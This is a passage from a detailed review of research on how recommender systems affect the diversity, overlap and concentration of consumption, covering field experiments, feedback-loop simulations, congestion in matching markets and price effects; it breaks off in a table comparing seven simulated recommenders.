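The old system gives superstars 79% of its recommendations, although they are the best match for only half of the viewers. Better inference corrects some of these mistakes, and concentration across the three types, measured by the HHI, falls from 0.66 to 0.62. The middle tail gains most because it has enough data for the improvements to help and enough viewers for the corrections to matter. Viewing rises because some people who would watch nothing if offered a superstar will watch the title that suits them best.

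Aridor and colleagues assume that the middle tail has the most to gain, and offer a separate statistical model to justify this for a mature system like Netflix's. The experiment is consistent with the explanation, but it tested many changes at once, so it can't show which of them moved recommendations away from superstars.

People finished 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. The average title they started was about the same quality as before, or slightly worse by some measures, probably because the better system led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped.

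Netflix employed all the authors and benefits from evidence that its recommender helps less famous titles. Random assignment and the sample size make the measured changes hard to doubt. The choice of what to measure matters more, and it leaves gaps. The number of distinct titles shows how many things a person watched, but not how different they were. Someone who goes from four detective series to five has watched more titles without widening her range.

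The paper also doesn't measure similarity between pairs of users. The fall in HHI might seem to settle the question, but overlap also depends on how much people watch. If T, the number of distinct titles per person, rises by 1.2% and the HHI falls by 1.2%, then T² × HHI changes by a factor of

1.012² × 0.988 ≈ 1.012

so two members would share about 1.2% more titles than before. Since each of them also watched about 1.2% more titles, the fraction they share would be practically unchanged. On this calculation, the improvements spread viewing over more titles without making people's choices noticeably less alike.

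Even that estimate is shaky, because the paper counts each episode of a series as a separate play, while the formula requires the number of distinct viewers. If fans of a hit series watched fewer episodes, the HHI would fall even if the series lost no viewers.

### Which conflicts the baseline explains

| Study | Baseline | One person's range | Overlap between people | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
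| Nguyen | Members who ignored recommendations | Narrowed less | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hosanagar and colleagues | Matched users without the add-on | More artists | Higher | Lower (Gini) |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | No consistent change | Not measured directly | Higher (Gini) |
| Holtz and colleagues | Popular podcasts by demographic group | Lower (entropy of categories) | Lower (categories) | Lower (Gini) |
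| Aridor and colleagues | Netflix's recommender two months earlier | More titles, range not measured | Not measured | Lower (HHI) |

The retail, Spotify and Netflix experiments have consistent results on concentration once we account for what the personalised system replaced in each. They fit a pattern in which demand is least concentrated without recommendations, more concentrated with a personalised system and most concentrated with a popularity list, and in which demand becomes less concentrated as the personalised system improves. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation gives the same ordering of the three conditions. The pattern remains a conjecture for real platforms, because it combines results from a department shop in 2013, podcasts in 2019 and television in 2025, and no one has observed all the steps in one place.

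Both studies compared recommendations with none, but concentration fell among iTunes users and rose among the retailer's customers. The type of recommender may explain the difference. The iTunes add-on relied mainly on musical similarity, so it could suggest an artist with few listeners, whereas the retailer's panels could suggest only what enough people had viewed or bought. Lee and Hosanagar point to the same distinction in earlier work, where content-based systems tended to spread demand and collaborative filters tended to concentrate it. But the studies differ in more than the algorithm, because the iTunes users chose to install the add-on and the retailer's customers did not choose their panel.

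The studies also disagree about whether recommendations widen or narrow each person's range. The iTunes users broadened their listening, and MovieLens members who followed recommendations narrowed less than others, but Spotify's personalised list narrowed people's listening. Part of the difference may come from the popularity list it was compared with, which is unusually mixed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Holtz and colleagues describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2020) that compared algorithm-driven and self-directed music listening on Spotify. The algorithmic listening was less diverse, and people whose listening became more diverse over time did so by shifting away from it. This is close to comparing recommendations with no recommendations, yet the result is the opposite of the iTunes study's. The Anderson study is also observational, and people may turn to algorithmic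 playlists when they want more of the same.

Some of the conflict over range comes from how the studies measured it. The iTunes study counted artists, the MovieLens study compared tags within blocks of ten films, the retail study used a Gini coefficient that could barely change, and the Spotify study used thirteen broad categories. A listener who adds thirty jazz artists to her library has widened her range by the iTunes measure and narrowed it by the Spotify measure. It will be unclear how much of the disagreement is real until researchers apply the same measures to the same people.

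### The experiment nobody has run

No study has measured the range of each person's choices, the overlap between people's choices and the concentration of demand in three groups on the same platform at the same time, with one group getting no recommendations, one a popularity list and one suggestions from a modern personalised system.

The nearest substitute is *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, which estimates what Netflix members would watch if the company replaced its current system with a random list, a popularity list or matrix factorisation. The researchers checked their model of viewers' choices with an experiment that randomly varied how prominently different kinds of title appeared in people's recommendations. They found that the current system combines high engagement with varied consumption. Even without targeting, recommending a title to an average viewer roughly triples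 the chance that she watches it. These are predictions from a model, and nobody has observed members using the alternatives. A random list is also still a recommendation, because it puts particular titles in front of people.

Defining "no recommendations" would be the hardest part of a real experiment. A retailer could remove a panel from a product page and leave the rest of the shop unchanged, but a streaming service whose homepage consists of recommendations would have to show something else. An alphabetical list would steer everyone towards titles beginning with A, creating the kind of overlap the experiment is meant to detect. A search box and the full catalogue, shuffled separately for each person, would be closer to neutral.

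To measure overlap, the platform should count each title once per viewer, compare only people in the same group, and report the number of shared titles alongside the Jaccard index. Comparing everyone's first twenty titles would hold the number of titles constant, but it would exclude people who never reach twenty, and a recommender that keeps more people watching would change who is excluded. Holtz and colleagues met this problem when personalisation brought in new podcast listeners.

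Such a test would mainly disadvantage the people without personalisation. The Netflix model's estimate that engagement would fall by 12% with a popularity list suggests why a company would hesitate to run one, although it would need only a small fraction of members. A group of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, so even a modest test could measure overlap precisely. It would have to last for months rather than weeks, because the model of Aridor and colleagues predicts that people will converge only after they have used up their familiar favourites.

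If that model is right, people with the personalised system should choose from a wider range than people with no recommendations, and their choices should overlap more. The popularity list should produce the most overlap. If overlap rose but people's range did not, popularity bias or a shared list of similar items would explain the result better than shared information about quality. If the modern system produced no more overlap than the shuffled catalogue, the coordination pattern would be specific to the older recommenders in which researchers first observed it.

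## What happens when the system learns from choices it influenced

The Netflix experiment lasted 60 days and the retail experiment two weeks. Over two years, a platform retrains its recommender many times, each time on choices that earlier recommendations helped to produce, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop. An effect that looks small after two months might grow with every round of training, level off or disappear, so the field results may not hold in the long run.

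### How a ranking turns into evidence of taste

People tend to pick items near the top of a list, and Chaney and colleagues included this habit in their simulation. Each user multiplies the value she expects from an item by a weight for its place in the list, then picks the item with the highest result. The weight for place n is n^−0.8, which gives 1 for the first item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. She therefore prefers the tenth item to the first only if she expects more than six times as much value from it.

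Suppose she takes the first item. The system records the choice, and unless its designers have corrected for position, the next round of training treats it as a sign of her taste. The system then ranks similar items higher for her and for people with similar histories, who click on them partly because they are near the top. The urn model has the simplest form of this loop, with a sales count instead of a trained model. The opposite mistake is harder to discover, because a system that underestimates how much someone likes documentaries rarely shows her any, and so collects little data that could correct the estimate.

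A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform, reported in Luo, Yao and Zhang's *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), suggests how long such learning can last. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform gave these clips a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once one clip had appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in an average daily feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% that week and was still 3.6% above the control group's level eight weeks later. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

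People's feeds also changed over the following eight weeks, with the share of game videos rising by 3.9% of its usual level and the share of book videos falling by 2.4%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the clips revealed an unmet demand for celebrity content, and that the retrained system then applied what it had learned to related categories. However, the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. The campaign may instead have got people used to watching late at night, when they prefer games. Because the platform's scores also depend on the time of day, some of the change in the feeds could have happened without retraining.

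### Training once and training repeatedly

Chaney and colleagues tested whether the loop itself makes people more alike. They simulated 100 users over 100 rounds (the paper also mentions 1,000, but both of its training schedules add up to 100). In each round, every user took one new item and ten more items were added to the catalogue. They compared six recommenders: a popularity list, content filtering, matrix factorisation, social filtering (which follows a user's friends), random ordering and an ideal system that ranked items by their true worth to each user.

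The ideal system is the baseline, as full information is in the 2019 model by Aridor and colleagues, so overlap counts as excess only when it exceeds the level under the ideal system.

In one version, users saw random suggestions for 50 rounds, then the researchers trained each recommender once and ran it for another 50. Users became slightly more like their nearest neighbours than they would have been with ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. In the other version, the researchers began training after ten rounds and retrained the recommenders in every round. Every system except the random one kept users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the gap grew over the rounds without a matching gain in utility, the value of what users consumed. The same was true when the researchers paired users at random, where the popularity list raised overlap most.

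Whichever recommender they used, people who did worse relative to the ideal generally had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a system which summarises everyone in a few numbers represents unusual tastes badly. This correlation across users does not show that becoming more like others made people do worse, because unusual tastes could have caused both.

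The two versions differ in more than the number of training rounds. A system trained once can recommend only items from the first 50 rounds. Users never take an item twice, so they use up the best of these and turn to the new items that the simulation mixes into their lists at random. This probably explains part of the return to the ideal level. A preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues gives better evidence that the loop is responsible. They weighted the training data to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations, and with repeated training this could raise utility and reduce overlap at the same time.

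*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender, instead of the original ten. Like the original, it found much more overlap with repeated training than with a single training. With a single training, overlap rose and then either fell or grew more slowly, so the return to the ideal level was less clear than in the original. The replication reduces the risk that the results came from programming errors or chance, but it keeps the original assumptions about how people choose.

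Chaney and colleagues' simulation differs from the explanation based on shared information because it assumes that users already know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them. The recommender can give them almost no new information, so it influences them through the order of the list. Users converge because the system ranks the same items near the top, which could happen even if those items were mediocre.

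### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues based their simulation on the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. They trained eight recommenders on six months of data, then simulated 24 months of choices, retraining each recommender at the end of every month. Simulated people made as many choices each day as their real counterparts had. For each choice, a person picked from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose unaided. The simulations used adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

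On Amazon, the average Jaccard index more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption for three of the eight systems. On Last.fm it rose by about 15% at most, and one system slightly lowered it. Concentration followed a similar pattern. With SpectralCF, a system that analyses the network linking users to items, the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 to 0.95. Coffee, the most popular product in the researchers' illustration, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

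Before the simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues ran accuracy tests that point to a likely reason for the differences. Among other things, the tests measured how much of the catalogue each system's suggestions covered.

| Recommender | Share of the Amazon catalogue it suggested at the start | Similarity between users at full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 1.7% | More than doubled |
| DCN-V2 | 4.1% | More than doubled |
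| BPR | 7.5% | More than doubled |
| The other five | 39% to 71% | Changed less |

SpectralCF drew everyone's recommendations from about 25 products, so it would have made people's choices more alike even without a feedback loop. On Last.fm it covered 57% of the artists and fell far short of doubling similarity. There too, the system with the narrowest coverage, DCN-V2, produced the largest rise. Accuracy was a poorer guide to the rise in similarity, since BPR was the third most accurate of the eight systems on Amazon.

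*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that used only Amazon purchases, points to the same conclusion. In it, LightGCN, another network-based system, suggested only the 20 most popular items. Each list had 20 places, so everyone got the same items, and similarity rose by up to 110%. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate system in the study, lowered similarity by up to 33%. Two systems described as personalised can therefore differ as much as a personalised system and a popularity list do.

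The simulated rise in similarity in the Amazon figures seems to concern the kinds of things people buy rather than specific brands. The 2025 study treats product categories as its items, and the examples in the 2026 paper, such as coffee and electrical outlets, suggest that it does too. Two people who buy different brands of coffee would then count as making the same choice.

### Does recommendation narrow people over time?

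The two papers by Barlacchi and colleagues reach different conclusions about how varied each person's consumption is. Both measure this with the individual Gini coefficient, which falls as a person's consumption becomes more even. The 2025 paper compared the coefficient across adoption rates at the end of the simulation. Full adoption lowered it by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, and the researchers concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity.

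The 2026 paper also tracked the coefficient month by month and found that it rose throughout the two years at every adoption rate, on both Amazon and Last.fm. At higher adoption rates, people's consumption started out more even but still became less diverse. The researchers therefore call the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory" and conclude that the loop gradually narrows what people consume.

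The results don't fully support that conclusion. Diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a suggestion, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Its effect is the difference in diversity between adoption rates at the same date, just as a field experiment compares treated and untreated people. By that comparison, recommendations made individual consumption more even in most cases, slightly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. This fits Nguyen's MovieLens study and the 2019 model, in which people's choices narrow less with recommendations than without them.

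The individual Gini coefficient can also rise when a person's habits have not changed. Suppose someone buys coffee every month, along with one product she has never bought before. After m months she has bought coffee m times and m other products once each, and her coefficient is

Gini = (m − 1) ÷ (2(m + 1))

| Months | Coffee purchases | Other products, bought once each | Individual Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
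| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 0.46 |

By this measure her consumption has become less diverse, although she has tried something new every month for two years. The coefficient rises quickly and then levels off, as the Last.fm curves do. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate it over a person's consumption history, and it will rise as that history grows for anyone with a few regular purchases. The coefficient does not measure how different the items are from one another.

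Overlap between people has a similar problem. If two people choose at random from 1,448 items, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.02 when each has taken 50 different items and 0.07 when each has taken 200. Longer histories therefore explain some of the rise in similarity over time on Amazon. The difference in similarity between adoption rates is better evidence, because simulated people make the same number of purchases at every rate.

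The rule for unaided choice matters as well. Someone who ignores the recommender chooses from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are her own most frequent purchases and 20% are random items that she has not tried. Within that set, the simulation scores each item mainly by its popularity:

score = G × log(1 + popularity) + a bonus for rare items + random noise

G is the person's own Gini coefficient, so the more unevenly she consumes, the more strongly popular items attract her. Without the bonus and the noise, and with the rule's randomness parameter set to 1, a person with a coefficient of 0.2 is about 2.5 times as likely to choose an item with 1,000 purchases as one with 10. At 0.5, she is about 9.5 times as likely. Uneven consumption leads her to choose popular items more often, which can make her consumption still more uneven. This feedback loop doesn't involve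 a recommender, and it may explain much of the decline at an adoption rate of zero.

"Unaided" choice in this simulation therefore resembles shopping with a bestseller shelf and a button for reordering past purchases. Because this baseline already steers people towards the same items, the simulation may understate how much recommendation aligns their choices. It may also overstate how much recommendation diversifies what each person consumes, because the baseline is so repetitive. The starting data are not free of recommendations either, since Amazon was already recommending products when its customers made these purchases.

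### Do simulated people choose as real people do?

The results of these simulations all depend on a rule for how people respond to a list. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested 14 such rules with five recommenders against the records of 2,461 MovieLens members. They simulated 24 monthly rounds and compared the films each simulated member chose with those the real member had rated.

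No rule suited everyone. The most successful one, which strongly favours items near the top of the list, gave the closest match to a member's mix of genres for at most 26% of members. Matching particular films was much harder. Even with the best combination of rule and recommender, a simulated member's monthly choices included a film that the real member chose that month only about 4% of the time. The rule that matched films best for three of the five recommenders also most often gave the worst match on genres. Giving each member the rule that had suited them best with one recommender slightly improved the match on genres with three of the other four.

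Ungruh and colleagues did not test whether people grew more alike, so their results don't overturn those of Chaney or Barlacchi and colleagues. But they make it hard to apply exact figures, such as a doubling of similarity, to a real shop. Comparing two recommenders under the same rule should be more reliable, although their ranking might change under another rule.

Yang and colleagues tried to make simulated shoppers more lifelike by using large language models. Each simulated shopper had a profile based on a real customer's purchases and a memory of its recent choices, and the researchers retrained the recommenders after every round. Two of the four systems were generative recommenders, which produce a sequence of codes that identifies an item, whereas older systems score every item in the catalogue. The generative systems generally kept each user's suggestions broader, and different users'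 suggestions converged more slowly. Larger models did better at keeping niche products in circulation. Codes based on past purchases led to more narrowing than codes based on product descriptions, possibly because purchase data carry popularity bias into the codes. The simulated shoppers had to take one of the suggested items in every round, which corresponds to an adoption rate of 1. The simulation therefore shows which systems narrow people's suggestions faster, but not what shoppers would do without them.

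### A year of listening on Spotify

Records of real listening avoid the problem of invented choice rules, but they make cause and effect harder to separate. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. They measured how close together each person's songs were on a map of musical similarity that Spotify had built from 850 million playlists. Their score therefore depends on how different the songs are, unlike Barlacchi and colleagues' individual Gini coefficient. That coefficient is the same for someone who splits her listening equally between two Beatles songs and someone who splits it equally between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

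Holtz and colleagues noted that algorithm-driven listening was less diverse than self-directed listening. The gap held for the great majority of subscribers, but Anderson and colleagues stress that it does not establish a cause. Their "algorithm-driven" category also includes charts and playlists compiled by editors, so the comparison is partly between choosing songs and letting someone else choose them.

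Spotify has a commercial reason to care about the long run. Among people who listened to similar amounts of music, those with the broadest taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those with the narrowest. This too is an association, and it may arise because keen music lovers both listen widely and stay subscribed.

In a separate one-week experiment with 540,000 users of the free service, Anderson and colleagues changed how songs were ranked in playlists devoted to particular decades. Ranking songs by closeness to the user's past listening, instead of by popularity, raised plays by 26% among people with narrow taste and by 10% among people with broad taste. A system that learns from plays would therefore get a stronger signal to keep offering similar songs to people whose listening was already narrow. The experiment was too short to show whether their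 listening then narrowed further.

The study's other evidence on change over time is inconclusive. Subscribers' diversity scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.56 with their scores a year later, so people who listened widely tended to keep doing so. But Anderson and colleagues adjusted each score to show a person's rank among people with similar activity, and those ranks would stay the same even if everyone's listening had narrowed together.

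## When more similar choices help people and when they harm them

More similar choices can leave people better or worse off. Even perfectly informed people would share some favourites, so overlap alone is not a sign of harm.

### Excess sameness

Excess sameness is the overlap between people's choices above what the same people would show if each knew exactly what every item was worth to them:

excess sameness = actual overlap − overlap with full information

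Ann and Ben each chose two of four items on a ring. Both chose items 0 and 2 after a recommender told them that those items had a common value of 0.6. That example assumed they had guessed their own tastes correctly. Suppose instead that Ann has underrated item 1 and Ben has underrated item 3. Each expected a private value of 0.3 from that item, but the true value is 0.9.

| | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Best pair | Pair chosen with the recommender |
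|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worth to Ann | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | {0,1}, worth 2.0 | {0,2}, worth 1.7 |
| True worth to Ben | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | {2,3}, worth 2.0 | {2,0}, worth 1.7 |

Ann and Ben chose the same pair, even though their best pairs have no items in common. The Jaccard index is 1 when it should be 0, so all of the overlap is excess. In the original version, {0,2} was the best pair for both of them, so the same choices contained no excess. A platform can't tell the two cases apart from their choices alone, because the cases differ in how much Ann and Ben would have enjoyed items they never tried.

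Ann would have chosen her best pair without any help, so the recommendation left her 0.3 worse off. The advice was still reasonable, because she expected 0.3 from item 1 and could be sure of at least the common 0.6 from item 2. Switching was a mistake only because her private value for item 1 turned out to be above 0.6. If her guesses are right on average, following such advice gains her 0.3 on average. Excess sameness therefore shows that people are missing something they would have liked better, but they can still be doing better than they would have done alone.

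### Variety and satisfaction in the simulation

The users simulated by Aridor and colleagues were in that position. The researchers measured welfare as the average value a user actually got from the 20 items she consumed. Recommendation raised welfare, even though it also produced the most overlap.

The welfare gain from recommendations shrank as ρ, the correlation between similar items, increased. Welfare with recommendations stayed flat, while welfare without them rose because users learned more about similar items from each one they tried. Recommenders should therefore help most in catalogues where liking one item is a poor guide to liking another.

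More varied consumption did not reliably mean higher welfare. The relationship depended on how strongly users disliked risk.

| Condition | Users indifferent to risk | Users who strongly dislike risk |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | More variety, lower welfare | No clear relationship |
| Recommendation | No clear relationship | More variety, higher welfare |
| Full information | No clear relationship | No clear relationship |

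The top-left cell arises because users who don't mind risk move to distant items mainly after an item they disliked. A wide range of choices is therefore often the result of several disappointments. Recommendations help cautious users by making distant items less risky.

These are correlations among simulated users, and variety itself has no value in the model. Each item is worth the same to a user whatever else she has consumed, so in the model someone who is tired of thrillers is no worse off for watching another. Some users can also lose even when the average user gains. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the people whose choices overlapped too much generally fell furthest short of what ideal recommendations would have given them.

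### Having something in common

Ann's welfare in this model doesn't depend on Ben's choices, but in life it often does, since people enjoy discussing a series their friends have also seen. Pariser objected to the filter bubble partly because he thought it takes away a shared frame of reference.

Suppose Ann and Ben each get an extra 0.2 from every film they have both watched. Watching the same two films is then worth 1.7 + 0.4 = 2.1 to each, more than the 2.0 they would each get from their separate best pairs. Whenever the extra value is above 0.15 per shared film, both are better off with an overlap that would look excessive if only private enjoyment counted.

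The size of this benefit in practice is unknown. The experiments at Netflix, Spotify and the Canadian retailer measured viewing, streams and purchases, but not what people gained from having watched, heard or bought the same things as others. The benefit also requires people to know that their choices overlap. If Chayka is right that viewers can't see one another's feeds, a recommender could make people's choices more alike without producing much of the conversation.

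### When there is not enough for everyone

Any number of people can watch the same film, but they can't all have the same hotel room, school place or job. In *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025) compare unlimited and limited supply using a model that splits an item's value into common quality and personal fit. A public ranking reveals only quality, while a personalised recommendation also reveals fit.

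With unlimited supply, both help. In a large market, the model implies that an accurate ranking alone gives people about 97% of the benefit of full information when fit has 20% of the weight. This share falls to 71% when quality and fit count equally, and to 24% when fit has 80% of the weight.

Scarcity changes the result. If there are as many people as items and each item can serve only one person, a ranking adds nothing to average welfare. When two guests choose between a room of quality 3 and a room of quality 1, a ranking may affect who gets the better room, but the total quality is always 4. Only information about fit can help them both, for example by telling a light sleeper that the plainer room is the quiet one, so that she gladly takes it and leaves the other to someone who prefers it. If there were spare rooms, a ranking would help guests avoid the worst ones.

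No two guests can end up in the same room, so it is their requests that become more alike, which harms them through queues and rejections.

In New York City, pupils rank their choices from more than 900 high school programmes, and an algorithm matches each pupil to one. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, used the city's 2024–25 data to simulate giving pupils from selected middle schools a list of every nearby, high-performing programme where the city had told them they had at least a 99% chance of an offer. In the simulation, acceptance rates fell steeply as more pupils followed the advice, and pupils with the fewest good programmes nearby suffered most. Giving everyone at a middle school the same list caused even more crowding.

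The researchers can reproduce the matching accurately, but they had to assume how many pupils would follow the advice. They then ran a randomised trial of personalised lists, limiting how many pupils would see each programme. Of the 444 applicants who received a list, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme. Of the 822 who did not, 10.5% applied to a programme that their list would have contained. In the two groups, 5.6% and 3.3% won a place at such a programme, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.071). No programme rejected an applicant to whom the researchers had recommended it. The trial shows that limited recommendations can avoid crowding, but it had no group with unlimited recommendations, so the crowding they might cause has only been simulated.

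Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) measured crowding among Danish job seekers in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*. They gave unemployed people information about vacancies and suggested occupations on an online dashboard, and varied the share of job seekers who received this advice from region to region. Where fewer than half received it, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5%. The gains shrank as more people received the advice. In their summary of the paper, the researchers warn that when everyone gets it, competition for the same vacancies can undermine the benefit.

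Systems that rank options separately for each person are prone to this. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes one such recommender and acknowledges that it may send many people to one vacancy. *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining* (2026) models a platform that keeps recommending a valuable but slow service even when it is busy. The long queue puts off later customers, and in a bad case the platform can earn only about half the revenue it would earn under the best policy.

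### Items that nobody tries

Crowding harms people who want the same thing at the same time. Similar choices can also harm people who arrive later, because a system gets no data on items that nobody chooses. The 2019 model leaves out this second harm by assuming that the recommender already has enough data to determine every item's common value, which means people must already have tried all 200 items.

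Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, studied the problem using two options of unknown worth. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth any value from −1 to 5, so people expect it to be worth 2. Option 2 is equally likely to be worth any value from −5 to 5, so they expect it to be worth 0. Each option's worth is fixed and the same for everyone. People arrive one at a time and each chooses once.

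Suppose a website honestly reports all the information it has. The first person takes option 1 and reveals its worth. The second person tries option 2 only if option 1 turned out to be worth less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everyone keeps choosing option 1, and in a quarter of those cases option 2 would have been better. Full reporting therefore leaves the whole population with the worse option about 21% of the time.

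Excess sameness would be zero in all those cases, because fully informed people would also all choose the same option, though a different one. The measure captures only lost individuality, so it doesn't show whether people have all settled on the wrong option.

A website can do better by revealing less. Suppose it recommends option 2 to the second person whenever option 1 turned out to be worth 1 or less, but doesn't tell her its exact value. She can work out that option 1 is then worth 0 on average, the same as option 2, so she has no reason to refuse. The chance that she tries option 2 doubles to one in three. By similar reasoning, the third person will accept a recommendation to try option 2 when option 1 is worth up to about 2.5. Three more people are enough to cover the remaining values, after which the website can recommend the better option to everyone. The people who explore early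 are sometimes worse off as a result. Kremer and colleagues report that the president of the navigation company Waze admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) applies the idea to new products that people would not try unprompted. In its simplest example, a good film is worth 1 to a viewer, a bad film is worth 0, and watching has a cost. In an invented illustration of the policy, 400 of 1,000 new films are good and watching one costs 0.5. A film picked blindly is worth only 0.4 on average, so nobody watches. The platform's own research identifies 50 of the good films.

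If the platform recommends only those 50, the other 350 good films stay undiscovered. If it recommends all 1,000, its advice is worthless and viewers ignore it. The best it can do is recommend the 50 to everyone and each unproven film to a random fifth of viewers. Each viewer receives 50 proven films, about 70 good unproven ones and about 120 bad ones, so half of her recommendations are good, which is just enough to make them worth following. In the example, the chance that the platform discovers a good film equals the share of viewers who watch it, so it finds about 70 more, and the next wave of viewers can choose from 120 proven films. The unproven films leave each viewer in the first wave worse off by 25, but the discoveries leave each viewer in the second wave better off by 35.

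In the fuller model, the platform makes very few unproven recommendations at first, makes more as its advice becomes more credible, and stops if no good news arrives. Here too, some people choose differently from others on purpose, and everyone who comes later benefits.

Both papers are theoretical and assume that people understand the platform's policy and reason about it correctly. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, reach similar results with weaker assumptions by showing each person the experiences of only some earlier people. Their design includes "focus groups" whose early choices can't influence one another. Kremer and colleagues also assume that one person's choice does not affect what another gets from the same option, which *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) criticises. This assumption fails in the Waze example, because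 a road that the app recommends to everyone stops being the fastest.

### Sellers and prices

When demand gathers on fewer products, other sellers lose customers, and prices may change for everyone. In *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) simulated this by training a collaborative filter on the ratings of artificial consumers. Without the filter, consumers inspected products at random, losing a little utility each time, until they found one good enough to buy. With it, each consumer first saw the product the filter predicted she would like best.

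The slides *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2025), on the same research, give results for three kinds of market. Central products are close to the middle of the range of tastes, and peripheral products are at the edges. The table shows changes relative to the market without recommendations, with prices held fixed.

| | Consumers differ in taste | Mixed | Consumers agree on quality |
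|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | +100% | +215% | +153% |
| Market share of central products | +21% | +141% | +72% |
| Market share of peripheral products | −21% | −16% | −38% |
| Consumers' net benefit | +1.2% | +2.7% | +5.8% |

Concentration rose sharply in all three markets, and consumers gained in all three, because they found better matches and spent less on searching.

When the researchers let sellers change their prices, prices rose by 15.1% where consumers differed only in taste and by 7.1% where they agreed on quality. The increases cancelled most of the consumers' gains and sometimes exceeded them. But prices rose most in the market where concentration had risen least, so more similar choices can't be the main reason. The better explanation is that a recommender sends a seller the people who like its product most, and they will pay more for it and are less inclined to keep looking.

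*The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) also found a trade-off between better matches and weaker price competition, in records of what visitors to Expedia's travel sites clicked on. Personalised recommendations helped people find less popular hotels that suited them. According to *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025), a review for the Norwegian competition authority, the same personalisation let hotels charge more. Prices can therefore rise even as demand spreads across more hotels.

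When Calvano and colleagues simulated a rule that showed everyone the same recommendations, prices fell, but the matches became so much worse that consumers were worse off overall. The latest account of the research, *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* (Calvano, 2026), concludes that recommenders probably leave consumers better off than searching on their own, although giving the algorithms more data can eventually reverse this.

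In other models, the effect on prices depends on the market. Pires and colleagues predict that recommending substitutes lowers prices in mature mass markets and raises them in young niche ones. In *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026), guiding people towards quality can lower all sellers' prices, but rewarding low prices too strongly can raise them. Besbes and colleagues find that the scarcer side of the market gets the benefit of better information. When rooms are short, hotels raise their prices until guests are no better off than before, but when there are rooms to spare, guests keep the gain.

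Concentration may also discourage new sellers. The Norwegian review describes a model by Nikhil Vellodi in which hiding the reviews of highly rated established firms encourages newcomers to enter and leaves consumers better off. The review also cites work by Daniel Ershov suggesting that easier entry can harm consumers if most newcomers are of poor quality or make good sellers harder to find.

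## What platform designers can do about the trade-off

Information that widens each person's choices may also make different people's choices more alike. Aridor and colleagues call this a trade-off, and their 2019 model predicts both effects. A designer needs to know whether every recommender faces this trade-off or only some do.

Part of the trade-off is arithmetic. If the overall spread of viewing stays the same, more variety within each person's viewing brings people's averages closer together. But a recommender can change the overall spread by sending people to parts of the catalogue that few of them would otherwise visit. People can also each watch a wide range of titles without having any in common, as in arrangement C of the ring example.

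### Seven recommenders in one simulated world

Anwar and colleagues tested how far the trade-off depends on the recommender. In their simulation, each item has a quality q and a genre g, and each user has a favourite genre p. Both g and p are positions on a line:

worth of the item to this user = q − |p − g|

Quality corresponds to the common value, and distance in genre corresponds to the private value. Most users and items lie near 0, the middle of the line, while niche users and items lie far out on either side.

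Each user knows her favourite genre but has only rough estimates of an item's quality and genre. The recommender gives her one or two more numbers about the item, and she predicts its worth with a weighted sum of all this information, using the same weights as every other user. To set the weights, the researchers first had the same users choose among other items in ten practice worlds, then fitted the weights to what those items turned out to be worth. In the main simulation, 1,000 users each choose one new item in each of 100 rounds, from a catalogue that grows from 10 items to 510. The researchers ran it 15 times for each recommender.

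One of the seven recommenders gives no information and serves as the baseline. The table compares the other six with it.

| Recommender | What it tells the user about an item | Differences between users' averages | Variety within one user's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| True genre | Its exact genre | Larger | Smaller |
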